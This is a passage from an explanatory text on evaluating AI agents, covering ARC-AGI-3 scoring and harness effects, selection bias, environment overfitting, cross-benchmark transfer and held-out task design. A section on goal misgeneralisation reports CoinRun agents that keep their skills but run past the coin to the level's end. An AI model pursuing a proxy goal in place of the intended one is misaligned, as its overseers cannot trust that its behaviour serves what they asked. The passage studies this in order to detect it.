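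Exploring well loses few points in this game. The ideal observer and the oracle are the two strongest players, and their scores differ by only about 4 points, even though the ideal observer has to discover the chemistry and the oracle does not. The points lost to experimenting therefore don't explain why the agent fails.

That leaves poor exploration, poor inference and poor planning. Wang and colleagues distinguished the first two by calculating how uncertain an ideal reasoner would still be about the chemistry after seeing the results of the agent's actions. They measured this uncertainty as entropy, which is 2 bits if four chemistries remain equally likely and 0 if only one remains. High entropy means the agent's experiments were uninformative, while low entropy with a low score means the agent had the evidence but did not use it.

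Testing whether planning is the obstacle requires a different change, which is to give the agent a description of the chemistry. The agent then no longer has to experiment or infer anything, and only has to choose a good sequence of potions. If its score rises sharply, planning was not the main obstacle. Wang and colleagues concluded from further experiments that neither the game's physical demands nor the need to plan several steps ahead fully explained the failure. The agent's specific weakness was identifying the hidden structure, and it had learned a strategy that ignored it.

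### ARC-AGI-3: the format

ARC-AGI-3 addresses a similar question for language models, using games whose rules the player has to discover. Each observation is a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours, or a short series of grids if something moves. Depending on the game, the player can use up to five keys, undo the last move or select a cell. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper includes the full instructions given to models, which begin "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." and do not state what counts as winning.

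Each ARC-AGI-3 game has several levels of increasing difficulty. The ARC Prize Foundation tested about ten members of the public on each game and kept only games that at least two of them completed. According to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, all ten players completed the public game r11l, but only 2 of 14 completed bp35.

### How the scoring works

The score depends on how many actions a player needs, and reasoning between moves costs nothing. The baseline for each level is a middling result among the first-time players who completed it. For each level that an agent completes:

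level score = (human baseline actions / agent's actions)²

If the human baseline for a level is 10 actions, an agent that completes it in 10 earns 100%, one that takes 20 earns 25%, and one that takes 50 earns 4%. Official runs stop at five times the human baseline, so 4% is about the lowest score a completed level can earn.

The paper gives two different maximum scores for a level. Its text caps the score at 115%, but its formula caps the ratio at 1.15 before squaring it, which would allow 132%. The current rules in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* set the maximum at 115%.

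Later levels count for more. The score for a game is an average in which level 1 has a weight of 1, level 2 a weight of 2 and so on. Suppose a game has five levels, each with a baseline of 10 actions. An agent completes the first four in 10, 20, 20 and 8 actions, and fails the fifth. Its level scores are 1, 0.25, 0.25, 1.15 and 0, so its game score is:

(1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 0.25 + 4 × 1.15 + 5 × 0) / 15 = 0.46

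It would be 0.50 under the paper's formula. A separate limit prevents quick play on some levels from making up for failure on others. For example, an agent that completes only the first four of five levels can score at most 10/15, or 67%. The benchmark score is the average over all games.

The squaring makes the total hard to interpret. An agent that completes every level with twice the baseline number of actions scores 25%, and so does an agent that plays a quarter of the games perfectly and completes no levels in the rest. The number of levels completed and the actions per completed level distinguish the slow agent from the one that understands only some of the games.

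A score of 100% is higher than average human performance because the baseline leaves out people who failed the level, and many players failed at least one. OpenAI estimated from the official records that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games.

### From below 1% to 100%

When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, the best of four leading models scored 0.50%, but scores then rose quickly. The most recent results in the table come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026). Provider Adapter is ARC Prize's name for the harness that preserves the model's hidden reasoning and summarises the history when it grows too long (compaction). All figures are percentages.

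| Model | Date | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | 0.50 | – |
| GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 0.43 | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 7.8 | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 30.2 | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7 | 98.6 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | by December 2026 | 49.8 | 97.5 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | by December 2026 | 70.3 | 100 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | by December 2026 | 81.2 | – |

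The table's standard column shows that newer models do far better than older ones under the same conditions. The rows show that the same model gains between 30 and 48 points with a different harness.

The harness also affects comparisons between models. GPT-6.2 Astra leads Gemini 4 Argon by about 20 points with the standard harness and by 2.5 points with the Provider Adapter. Part of the larger gap probably comes from how well each model copes when it has only its own notes. But both models score close to the maximum with the Provider Adapter, so the smaller gap may understate the difference in how well they play.

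### What GPT-5.6 Sol could not remember

OpenAI investigated the effect of the harness after GPT-5.6 Sol's low score. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and short notes, but without the reasoning behind them it had to interpret the game again on each turn.

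The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. A grid has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, only about 42 grids fit. One level in the public game vc33 needs about 50 actions, so a model playing it as efficiently as a person would no longer have its opening moves in the conversation by the time it finished.

OpenAI ran the same model again with its reasoning retained and with compaction instead of the cutoff. Its score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text. The 38.3% should be compared with the 13.3% rather than the 7.8% in the table, which comes from the unpublished games, which are harder.

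The experiment shows convincingly that the harness limited the model's performance, but not how much each setting contributed, because OpenAI published a score only for the two together. Two more runs, each with only one of the settings, would separate the effect of losing reasoning from the effect of losing old observations.

According to the news site The Decoder, François Chollet, who designed the benchmark, accepted general-purpose settings of this kind as long as they were not developed for ARC-AGI-3 and are available to every customer. He acknowledged that comparisons between companies become less even when each uses its own settings, and asked for clear reports of settings and costs.

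GPT-6 Astra's results add a clue about what the lost reasoning costs. ARC Prize tested it at several levels of reasoning effort, which control how much the model thinks before each move:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The widely quoted figures of 62.7% and 99.9% therefore come from different effort settings, maximum and high respectively. At equal effort, the gap is 36 points at the maximum setting and 45 points at the high setting.

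More thinking raised the score by 24 points with the standard harness but made no consistent difference with the Provider Adapter. This fits OpenAI's explanation: a model that has to work out the game again on every move benefits from more time to do so. The results are not conclusive, because scores near 100% have little room to rise.

A harness can also do more than preserve memory. NVIDIA (2026) reports that its agent system raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30% to 100%. As with the Kepler harness, only the higher score was measured on the public games, so the comparison overstates how much the system helped.

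### Reinterpreting the early scores

Before these experiments, researchers had good reason to look for faults in the models' reasoning. For *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize reviewed 160 replays along with the models' reasoning and found three common kinds of failure. In one, called "True Local Effect, False World Model", a model understood what a single action did but misunderstood the game as a whole. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* attributed scores below 1% to these three patterns.

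The replays show what the models did, but they are much weaker evidence of why. For example, ARC Prize looked for places where a model abandoned a correct hypothesis. Poor judgement could cause that, but so could a harness that deletes the reasoning behind the hypothesis. An agent without a record of its experiments may repeat them, which looks like weak exploration. An agent that loses its plan between moves may start on a different one, which looks like weak planning. Forgetting seems less likely to explain why an agent holds on to a wrong idea, but it could if the agent's notes keep the idea without the doubts about it.

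An experiment with Claude Opus 4.6 supports the memory explanation for at least one game. A team at Duke University built a harness that lets the model search its past actions with Python code. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that with this harness, the model's score on a version of the game tr87 rose from 0% to 97.1%. The model could evidently read the grid and send valid moves, so neither problem explains the 0% score. But on bp35, it scored 0% with or without the Duke harness. The team had developed the harness on three other public games, and the ARC Prize Foundation concluded that such harnesses do not transfer reliably.

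The harness does not explain all the early failures. GPT-5.6 Sol still scored only 38.3% on the easier games after OpenAI's changes. With the standard harness, the best score rose from 0.50% to 81.2% in nine months, so the models must have improved greatly. OpenAI's comparison covers only GPT-5.6 Sol, so GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 might have gained a lot or very little from retained reasoning. Their scores below 1% therefore neither establish nor rule out weak exploration or weak planning.

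The standard harness usefully measures how well a model plays when it can pass only its own written notes from one move to the next. Claude Fable 5.2's score of 81.2% shows that a model can do this well. But the comparison with people is less even than it appears, because people also remembered what they had been thinking a moment earlier. ARC Prize's statement that humans and models received identical information is true of the instructions and the available actions, but not of this memory.

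The method from Alchemy could show what an early model lacked. An evaluator would first preserve the model's reasoning and history. If the model still failed, the evaluator would state the goal in the next run and the rules in another. If the model succeeded with the rules but not with the goal alone, that would suggest a problem with exploration or modelling. If it failed with both, that would suggest a problem with planning and execution. These runs would need games the model had not already played, or separate copies of the model that kept nothing from earlier attempts.

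High scores need the same scrutiny. In a 2025 competition on preview games, the winning entry scored 12.58% on three hidden games. Leading language models scored far lower on the full benchmark the following March, but the two tests used different games, so the scores are not comparable. The winning entry used a small network to predict which actions would change the screen, then tried as many promising actions as it could. It earned its points by efficient search and showed little sign of the goal-setting that the benchmark also aims to test.

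### The right skill and the wrong goal

An agent can also fail because of goal misgeneralisation, in which it keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue a goal that matched the intended one only during training.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, for example, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) describe an experiment in which they moved the coin in CoinRun. The agents still jumped over obstacles and avoided enemies, but they usually ran past the coin to the end of the level. They picked it up mostly when it was in their way.

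The reward was correctly specified, since the agent earned it only for reaching the coin. In the training levels, however, reaching the coin always coincided with reaching the far end, so training did not favour one goal over the other. When the researchers placed the coin at random in even a few per cent of the training levels, agents missed it much less often.

The score alone would make this look like incompetence. Suppose two agents each play 100 levels with the coin in its usual place and 100 with the coin moved:

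| | Coin in usual place: reaches coin | Coin moved: reaches coin | Coin moved: reaches far end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 95 | 20 | 93 |
| Agent B | 95 | 20 | 22 |

Both agents score 20% when the coin moves. Agent A still crosses nearly every level, so it has kept its skill but is pursuing the wrong goal. Agent B rarely gets far, perhaps because the coin's new position confuses it and it falls into pits. More practice at jumping might help agent B, but it wouldn't teach agent A to go for the coin.

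The last column distinguishes them, and an evaluator can fill it in only by recording where the agent went as well as whether it earned the reward. To choose what to record, the evaluator has to guess which other goals the agent might have learned. Good candidates are things that always accompanied the reward in training. The robot arms that picked up whichever object stood in the target's usual place are a similar case, because the target was nearly always in that place in their demonstrations.

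An agent's behaviour can fit several goals. Agent A may be trying to reach the wall at the end of the level, or it may simply be moving right. Mirrored levels, in which the agent starts at the right and the end wall is on the left, would distinguish the two. Running left to the end wall would show that the agent was seeking the wall, while pressing against the right-hand edge would show that it had learned only to move right.

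## Evidence on whether results carry over to new tasks

High scores, explanations of an agent's failures, and claims that one method is better than another are more useful if they also hold for tasks the evaluator has not tried. All three can look stronger than they are when researchers choose a method by its results on a set of tasks and then report those same results.

### Why the best result is usually too good

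Suppose a team tries 20 variants of an agent that differ only in their learning rate. All 20 are in fact equally good, with a true normalised score of 0.50. The team measures each variant with a standard error of 0.03, which means that a measured score typically misses the true one by about 0.03. Some variants will be lucky. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the best of 20 scores is on average 1.87 standard errors above the true level:

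1.87 × 0.03 = 0.056

The team will therefore pick a variant that appears to score about 0.556, even if nobody cheats. Its expected score on new tasks is only 0.50, because the luck that raised its first score does not carry over.

| Equally good variants tried | Expected excess of the best score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.035 |
| 20 | 0.056 |
| 100 | 0.075 |
| 1,000 | 0.097 |

The excess grows slowly with the number of variants, but in direct proportion to the standard error. If the error comes from differences between training runs, four times as many runs would halve it, but many teams cannot run that many. Patterson, Neumann and colleagues warn in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) that the scale of typical experiments often conflicts with the need for statistical evidence. Researchers now commonly test agents on dozens of tasks, with the equivalent of 30 days of experience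 on each.

Choosing the highest-scoring variant still helps when the variants' true scores differ. If those true scores also have a standard deviation of 0.03, the highest-scoring of 20 variants will look about 0.079 better than the average variant, and about half of that difference, 0.040, will be real.

Even the half of the advantage that is real may not carry over to other tasks. If a learning rate suits the five games in a development set particularly well, its advantage will reappear every time the team reruns those games with new random seeds, but it may not appear on other games. Rerunning the winner on the same games corrects for lucky training runs, but the team must test it on new games to find out whether the advantage was specific to the old ones.

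Selection distorts comparisons most when one side gets more tries. If a team tests 20 variants of its own method and runs an older method once, selection gives the new method an average advantage of 0.056. If both methods get 20 tries and their scores are equally noisy, selection inflates both results by about the same amount, so the effects roughly cancel.

Castro gives an example of how much tuning can matter. The researchers who introduced Atari 100k, the two-hour version of the Atari benchmark, claimed that their method, SimPLe, outperformed Rainbow on it. Another team then tuned Rainbow for the shorter training time and found that it significantly outperformed SimPLe.

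### Environment overfitting

Whiteson, Tanner and colleagues described "environment overfitting" in their 2011 paper *Protecting Against Evaluation Overfitting in Empirical Reinforcement Learning*. It occurs when researchers fit a learning algorithm so closely to the environment in which they evaluate it that it does poorly in other environments for which they intended it. This differs from an agent memorising its training levels, where the trained policy is too specialised rather than the algorithm that produces it.

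Their extreme example of overfitting is Mountain Car, the task of rocking a car out of a valley. Researchers have long known the best policy, so an "algorithm" that simply contains it would beat every algorithm that has to learn, even though it could not learn anything. Most overfitting is unintentional and less blatant. Designers usually have a simulator, so they can try as many settings as they like, and with each trial they learn more about the environment they will use for the final test.

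A team that wants to control one type of helicopter has good reason to specialise its algorithm for helicopters, even if the algorithm then plays chess badly. Whiteson and colleagues therefore ask researchers to specify a target distribution, which states the environments the algorithm should work in and how common each one is. Adapting the algorithm to this distribution is desirable, but it overfits if it is adapted to the particular environments used in the evaluation at the expense of the rest of the distribution.

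One proposal is to test each algorithm on environments drawn at random from the range it is meant to handle. In an "open" evaluation, designers know the range and can draw as many practice environments as they like, but the final test uses fresh ones. In a "secret" evaluation, they get only a fixed sample for practice, and a trusted third party keeps the rest hidden. The secret version protects better against a poorly chosen range, because designers cannot exploit its peculiarities. But secrecy is hard to maintain for years, so this version suits competitions better than long-term comparisons.

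In a small experiment, Whiteson and colleagues made randomised versions of Mountain Car and two other classic tasks, in which the agent's observations can cover very different numerical ranges. They compared three agents. One used a fixed range wide enough for every version, one adjusted its range to what it had observed so far, and one received the correct range in advance. For each agent, they tried 3,024 combinations of settings on 25 environments and tested the best combination on 100 others.

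If all 3,024 candidates were equally good, the highest-scoring one would still look about 3.5 standard errors better than it was, so testing on the 100 new environments was essential. In those environments, the agent that adjusted its range did significantly better than the fixed-range agent in all three tasks, and about as well as the agent that knew the correct range. In a single familiar environment, a designer could have found the correct range by trial and error, and adjusting it would have shown no benefit. Testing on one environment can therefore hide a useful ability, as well as make a poor one look better than it is. The researchers acknowledge that they designed the variations to favour adjustment, so the experiment demonstrates the procedure, not the general value of their agent.

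### How researchers stopped separating the games

Bellemare and colleagues applied the same principle to Atari a year later, tuning on some games and testing on others, but many researchers have since stopped keeping the two sets separate. Many also use only some of the games to save computing time, and Castro reports that their choice of games varies considerably.

Researchers both develop and compare methods on the 26 games in Atari 100k. In November 2026, *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* still compared new methods with older ones on the same games. Each team may try only a few variants, but together the teams have tried a great many over the years, and later researchers tend to build on the ones that did well. Variants are therefore selected across the whole field, and no single paper records how many were tried.

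### The choice of games can decide the ranking

Castro compared DQN and Rainbow on several subsets of Atari games, with five training runs per game, and summarised each subset by the interquartile mean. The ranking of the two agents changed from one subset to another, so a researcher who used only one subset could have found either agent to be better, depending on the subset.

Published scores for two stronger agents show how this happens. *Bigger, Better, Faster* (Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2023) introduced BBF and compared it with EfficientZero, an earlier agent that plans with a learned model of the game. The table gives both agents' raw scores on six of the 26 games in Atari 100k.

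| Game | BBF | EfficientZero |
|---|---|---|
| *Frostbite* | 2,385 | 296 |
| *Kangaroo* | 6,615 | 724 |
| *Road Runner* | 33,427 | 17,751 |
| *Asterix* | 3,946 | 25,558 |
| *Gopher* | 1,331 | 3,260 |
| *Q\*bert* | 4,447 | 14,449 |

BBF scored higher on 16 of the 26 games and EfficientZero on 10. If a researcher drew five of these games at random, EfficientZero would score higher on most of them about 27% of the time. The choice of average also changes the ranking. BBF is ahead on the interquartile mean of the normalised scores (1.045 to 1.020), but EfficientZero is ahead on the median (1.116 to 0.917). Some of the differences could be luck, because EfficientZero's scores come from only three runs per game, against 50 for BBF.

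Castro recommends that researchers state which games they used for tuning and which for evaluation, keep the two sets separate if possible, and compare algorithms only on the evaluation games. Castro also prefers results for individual games to a single total. Estimating the total from a representative subset such as Atari-5 takes less computation, but still summarises performance in a single number.

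### BBF on games outside its development set

Schwarzer and colleagues checked whether they had overfitted to Atari 100k. After developing their agent, BBF, on the benchmark's 26 games, they tested it on 29 others. They also turned on sticky actions, which randomly repeat the agent's earlier moves and are not used in Atari 100k.

BBF scored lower on the 29 new games than on the 26 games used to develop it. This could mean that it overfit to the development games or that the new games are harder. DQN provides a control because its developers did not use Atari 100k, and its score dropped even more on the new games. After about two hours of play per game, BBF roughly matched DQN with 500 times as much training, on both sets of games. If BBF's results had depended on peculiarities of the development games, it should have fallen behind DQN on the new ones.

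The team also removed BBF's components one at a time on the new games, using a version of the agent that needed less compute because it learned less often from each experience. Every component mattered, including periodic resets of the network, a penalty on large weights, and a schedule that changes how many steps ahead the agent looks when it updates its estimates. The conclusions about which components help therefore carried over as well.

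Schwarzer and colleagues add that most components helped more on the new games than on the old ones, but part of this difference arises because they measured the loss from removing each component as a percentage of the full agent's score. If removing a component lowers the score by 0.1, the loss is 10% for an agent that scores 1.0 and 25% for one that scores 0.4.

This is good evidence that an agent developed carefully on 26 games can also work on others. The evidence does not extend far beyond Atari, because the 29 other games run on the same console, with the same kind of screen and joystick. Most of BBF's components also came from earlier Atari agents, so the 29 games were new to this project but probably not to the people who designed its parts.

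The ranking of agents can depend on how long they train, even when the games are the same. SR-SPR, one of BBF's predecessors, builds on an earlier agent called SPR. It clearly outperformed SPR at 100,000 steps, the training length its developers designed it for, but that advantage had faded by one million steps. BBF stayed ahead of both.

### Comparing methods across benchmarks

Moving to a different benchmark changes more than moving to new Atari games. Fujimoto, D'Oro and colleagues (2025), in *Towards General-Purpose Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, tested their method, MR.Q, with one set of hyperparameters in 118 environments from four benchmarks:

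| Benchmark | Environments | What the agent observes | Best method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gym locomotion | 5 | Numbers, such as joint positions | TD7 |
| DeepMind Control | 28 | Numbers | MR.Q |
| DeepMind Control, visual | 28 | Images | MR.Q |
| Atari | 57 | Images | DreamerV3 |

Each of the other methods ran with its authors' recommended settings, fixed across the environments of each benchmark. None repeated its best performance on another benchmark. DreamerV3 led on Atari but did worse in Gym than TD3, an algorithm from 2018, and completely failed to learn the simulated dog and humanoid tasks in DeepMind Control. Gym locomotion and DeepMind Control both simulate bodies in the same physics software, but the earlier methods that led on either one did not lead on the other.

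When results fail to carry over to new tasks, it is partly because researchers tune methods very differently for different benchmarks. Fujimoto and colleagues compare nine settings of Rainbow, a standard method for Atari, with those of TD3, a standard method for simulated bodies, and only three are the same. TD3's learning rate is 16 times Rainbow's, and Rainbow takes 20 times as many random steps before it starts learning.

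MR.Q did well on all four benchmarks, but the comparison favours it because its designers chose settings that worked across them. The results show that a single configuration can work in very different environments, but not how MR.Q would do on a fifth benchmark. Its designers also note that it is not equipped for hard exploration problems or tasks that require memory.

Their most useful evidence on whether results carry over comes from testing 12 changes to MR.Q's design on all four benchmarks, with five runs each. The table shows how six of these changes affected the average score. Because the benchmarks use different scales, the signs are easier to compare across columns than the sizes.

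| Change | Gym | Control | Control, visual | Atari |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use a linear function to estimate value | −1.17 | −0.58 | −0.41 | −1.35 |
| Stop training the network to predict what happens next | −0.56 | −0.19 | −0.07 | −0.78 |
| Update values from one step of reward instead of several | −0.33 | −0.04 | −0.03 | −0.70 |
| Predict only one step ahead | +0.07 | −0.01 | −0.04 | −0.33 |
| Use squared error for predicted rewards | +0.10 | −0.06 | −0.05 | −0.79 |
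| Stop rescaling rewards | −0.04 | −0.01 | 0.00 | +0.18 |

Small effects in Gym did not reliably predict effects on other benchmarks. A team that tested only in Gym could have adopted squared error for a gain of 0.10, which may have been due to chance, and lost 0.79 on Atari. But every change that lowered the Gym score by at least 0.3, including two that the table leaves out, also lowered the scores on the other three benchmarks.

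Obando-Ceron, Araújo and colleagues (2024), in *On the consistency of hyper-parameter selection in value-based deep reinforcement learning*, examined the same problem for individual hyperparameter settings and introduced a score for how consistently a setting performs when the training conditions change. If a learning rate is the best of five in one game and the worst of five in another, tuning on the first game picks the worst of the five for the second. Castro, who took part in the study, reports that agents were quite sensitive to their hyperparameters, and that the sensitivity and the resulting ranking of algorithms varied widely between environments.

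When a method fails on a new benchmark with its old settings, the failure is hard to interpret, because the method may be unsuitable or may only need a different learning rate. Users who will have to take the method as it is should keep the settings fixed, but those who will have time to retune should allow every method the same modest amount of tuning on the new benchmark, using tasks other than the final test tasks.

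### Learning rules that worked far from where they were found

Some methods have carried over much further. Researchers have used computers to search for learning rules, the formulas an agent uses to update itself from experience. An automatic search can try far more candidates than a person can, so it has more opportunity to overfit, which makes good results in unfamiliar environments more impressive.

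*Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh et al., 2020) used only toy environments to search for a complete learning rule, including what the agent should predict and how it should learn from its predictions. The rule nevertheless achieved, in the paper's words, "non-trivial performance" on Atari games. This modest claim means that agents using the rule learned to play, not that they matched the best agents designed by people. But toy environments differ much more from Atari games than Atari games do from each other.

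*Evolving Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Co-Reyes, Miao and colleagues, 2021) describes an automated search for learning algorithms that used simple control tasks and grid worlds. Starting from nothing, the search rediscovered temporal-difference learning, a basic method in which an agent corrects each prediction of future reward using the reward it receives and its next prediction. Starting from DQN, it produced two algorithms that did well on other simple tasks and on Atari games. Both resemble methods that people had recently designed to stop agents from overestimating the value of their actions. Overestimation is a problem in many environments, which probably helps to explain why the solution carried over.

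In *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (*Nature*, 2025), Google DeepMind researchers searched for a reinforcement-learning rule using the experience of many agents in a large number of complex environments. The rule they found beat all existing ones on Atari. It also did better than several leading algorithms on difficult benchmarks not used in the search, including Procgen.

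The results on unseen benchmarks are more convincing than those on Atari, because the search included Atari games. They show that a method selected on a development set can still work elsewhere. In all three cases, a general way of learning carried over, but each agent still trained from scratch in its new environment. The results therefore do not conflict with MR.Q's, where the finer details of a method often suited only one benchmark.

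### Harnesses on new games

Developers of language-model agents can overfit a harness to particular tasks, just as other developers can overfit a learning rate. The ARC Prize Foundation built an extreme example, a harness that scores 100% on all the public ARC-AGI-3 games by replaying moves recorded from people. Like the Mountain Car "algorithm" with the best policy built in, this harness would be useless on any other game.

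To test more serious attempts, the foundation hired researchers to build general-purpose harnesses around three public games, ls20, ft09 and vc33. It then ran the harnesses on the full public set, which the researchers had not seen. *ARC-AGI-3* describes the results as extremely bimodal, meaning that a harness tended either to work very well or not to help at all. With the Duke harness, for example, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on the variant of tr87 but 0% on bp35.

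Neither tr87 nor bp35 was among the three development games, so the 97.1% is a success on a new game. The two scores therefore do not show that such harnesses fail on new games in general. The harness carried over to one game but not the other, so the 49% average is far from both scores. The harness's developers could not have known in advance which game it would work on.

The foundation's unpublished games are a stricter test because their rules overlap little with those of the public games. They are also harder, so a lower score on them does not by itself measure overfitting. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones with the standard harness, which is not tailored to particular games. An evaluator could use this drop as a control when estimating how far a specialised harness has overfitted, much as Schwarzer and colleagues used DQN. If the specialised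 harness loses a much larger share of its score, overfitting is a likely reason.

The strongest evidence in the other direction is GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect performance on the semi-private games with the Provider Adapter harness. ARC Prize reports that the model needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels. The model's developers had no access to the games, and the harness contains no strategies for them, so memorised solutions are a poor explanation. The model may have been trained on similar games, but it clearly applied what it had learned to games with unfamiliar rules.

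The two results are compatible because they concern different changes. The Duke harness added a strategy for finding and using past actions, which suited some games better than others. The Provider Adapter preserves information that would help in almost any long task, and GPT-6 Astra is also a much stronger model.

### Training and self-written lessons

Xi and colleagues found limited transfer after training a language model in one environment, and training in several at once does not fully avoid this. In *ATLAS*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) trained three versions of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on expert demonstrations from ten environments, then tested them in those ten and four others. The first version learned from every step, the second (their own method, also called ATLAS) from only the roughly 30% of steps that another model selected as critical, and the third from the 30%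 that the original model predicted least accurately. The table gives average scores out of 100.

| Model | Ten training environments | Four new environments |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 before training | 27.7 | 27.2 |
| Trained on every step | 60.5 | 36.2 |
| Trained on critical steps (ATLAS) | 65.9 | 38.4 |
| Trained on the least predictable steps | 53.2 | 22.1 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, without this training | 67.3 | 72.4 |

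ATLAS gained 38 points in the training environments and 11 in the new ones. The three training methods kept their order, although ATLAS's lead over training on every step shrank from 5.4 points to 2.2. But the version trained on the least predictable steps scored far above the original model in the training environments and below it in the new ones. The comparison with GPT-4 Turbo would have misled an evaluator most, because the small model nearly matched it in the training environments but scored 34 points lower in the new ones. These models are now old, but newer ones can falsely seem equal in the same way if only one of them has trained on the test environments.

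Some agents try to improve by writing down lessons from their own attempts, without any change to the model. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested three such systems in *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them*. One stores lessons in a memory, one writes reusable skills, and one modifies its own harness. The tests covered ten language models and four environments: household tasks, customer service with software tools, online shopping and web browsing.

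For each model, the researchers collected tasks that it had failed three times in a row. The agent then worked through these tasks. After each failure, it revised its lessons without being told the correct answer or whether it had succeeded, then retried the task once. At intervals, the researchers froze the lessons and tested the agent on a fixed set of other tasks.

The agents solved some of the tasks they had previously failed, but rarely made lasting progress on the other tasks, and some got worse. Extending the sequence to 800 household tasks did not change this. With the skill-writing system, the 27-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5 solved more of the household tasks it had previously failed than the 4-billion version did, but its score on the other tasks still fell. That system keeps a new skill only if it improves results on a separate validation set, which seems to have made the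 scores steadier but did not produce large gains.

The repair rates probably overstate what the agents learned. An agent that solves a task 20% of the time has a 41% chance of failing it four times in a row, three times in the preliminary runs and once in the main run. Even if the agent learns nothing, it still has a 20% chance of solving the task on the next try. This is the selection effect in reverse, because researchers who choose tasks that agents failed should expect better results next time.

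To find out why the lessons were of so little use elsewhere, Zhao and colleagues examined how the agents had formed them. In the customer-service tasks, a wrong explanation of the failure lay behind 44–53% of the updates they reviewed with Qwen3.5-27B, depending on the system, and 39% with GPT-5.6 Sol. Other lessons left out an important condition. In one case, an agent that should have gone back before starting a new search concluded that it should always leave a page of results.

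The researchers then kept only the lessons they had checked and found correct. Success on the original tasks rose modestly in all five set-ups, which suggests that the content of the lessons mattered. On the other tasks, however, four of the five set-ups did no better than an agent with no lessons. The correct lessons were often too specific to the steps and conditions of the task that had produced them.

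Telling the agents how an attempt had been scored, or letting them investigate a failure further, helped only a little on other tasks. Learning from successful attempts helped considerably more. Successes may be more informative because they show a complete sequence of actions that works. But the researchers took them from tasks that the model had already solved three times in a row, so the improvement may also be due to the tasks being easier. Giving agents both a successful and a failed attempt at the same task would separate the two explanations.

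### Which claims are most at risk

Image recognition offers a useful comparison because thousands of teams had tuned their methods on the same public test set. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht and colleagues built a new test set for ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, by following the original procedure as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 11–14 percentage points, but the methods ranked in largely the same order. The researchers attributed the drop to slightly harder images rather than to years of tuning on the old test set.

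Absolute scores carry over least well to new tasks. They fell on the new photographs, on BBF's 29 new games and in the four new environments in *ATLAS*. Selection raises scores on the development set, and new tasks can also be harder for reasons unrelated to selection. A score such as "0.9 for memory" therefore applies only to tasks much like those the evaluator used.

Rankings hold up better when the difficulty changes equally for every method and researchers have had similar opportunities to tune each one. ImageNet roughly met both conditions, and its large test set limited the effect of chance. Reinforcement learning often lacks these advantages, since researchers average a few runs over a few dozen games. After a search through 20 variants, selection alone can produce a lead of 0.03, but not one of 0.3. Even a large lead may disappear on another benchmark, as DreamerV3's did.

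How well a diagnosis carries over to new tasks depends on the evidence behind it. Researchers showed that a method needed a certain component by removing it and measuring the drop in performance. These findings held on BBF's new games and, when the effect was large, across all four of MR.Q's benchmarks. Agents' explanations of single failures carried over much less well, and were often wrong even for the original task.

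A capability profile should predict which new tasks an agent will fail, but there is little evidence on whether it does. The closest test is by Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, who based their predictions on ratings of each question's demands. The predictions were less accurate on unfamiliar benchmarks but still useful. However, few of the questions came from interactive tasks.

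## Choosing and protecting a held-out task set

To test whether a result carries over to new tasks, an evaluator needs a held-out set of tasks that nobody used to produce that result. The evaluator therefore does most of the work before the test, when deciding what to claim, how to divide the tasks and which choices to fix.

### The procedure in order

1. State the claim. "Method A has a better memory than method B" is too vague to test. A testable version is "On tasks where the agent has to remember a cue for 10 to 100 steps, A's mean normalised score is higher than B's when each method uses one setting for all tasks." The evaluator should also decide how small a difference is worth detecting, because this determines how many tasks to hold out.
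2. Split the tasks into a development set and a held-out set before tuning anything.
3. Freeze the method. This includes the code, the hyperparameters or the rule for choosing them, the length of training, the number of runs and the statistical analysis. For a language model, it also includes the model version, the prompt and the harness.
4. Run every method on the held-out tasks once. If a computer crashes, the evaluator can repeat the run and report having done so. A run in which the agent fails to learn is a result and has to stay in the average.
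5. Report the scores on both sets. A reference method that nobody tuned on the development tasks helps to show whether a drop comes from harder tasks or from overfitting.

In *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, Patterson and colleagues warn against starting without a hypothesis, because a researcher who does so can keep changing the environment or the performance measure until the new algorithm wins.

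Since there is only one run, the evaluator should check the tasks for faults beforehand, using agents that are not part of the comparison. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that its designers ran random play for up to a million steps to find crashes and to make sure that luck alone could not complete any level after the first. They also replayed recorded wins and losses to confirm that the same moves always gave the same outcome.

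### Splitting by capability

Suppose an evaluator has 30 tasks, five for each of six capabilities. Within each capability, a random draw assigns three tasks to the development set and two to the held-out set, for totals of 18 and 12. Drawing the 12 held-out tasks from all 30 at once would have about a 34% chance of leaving at least one capability without any.

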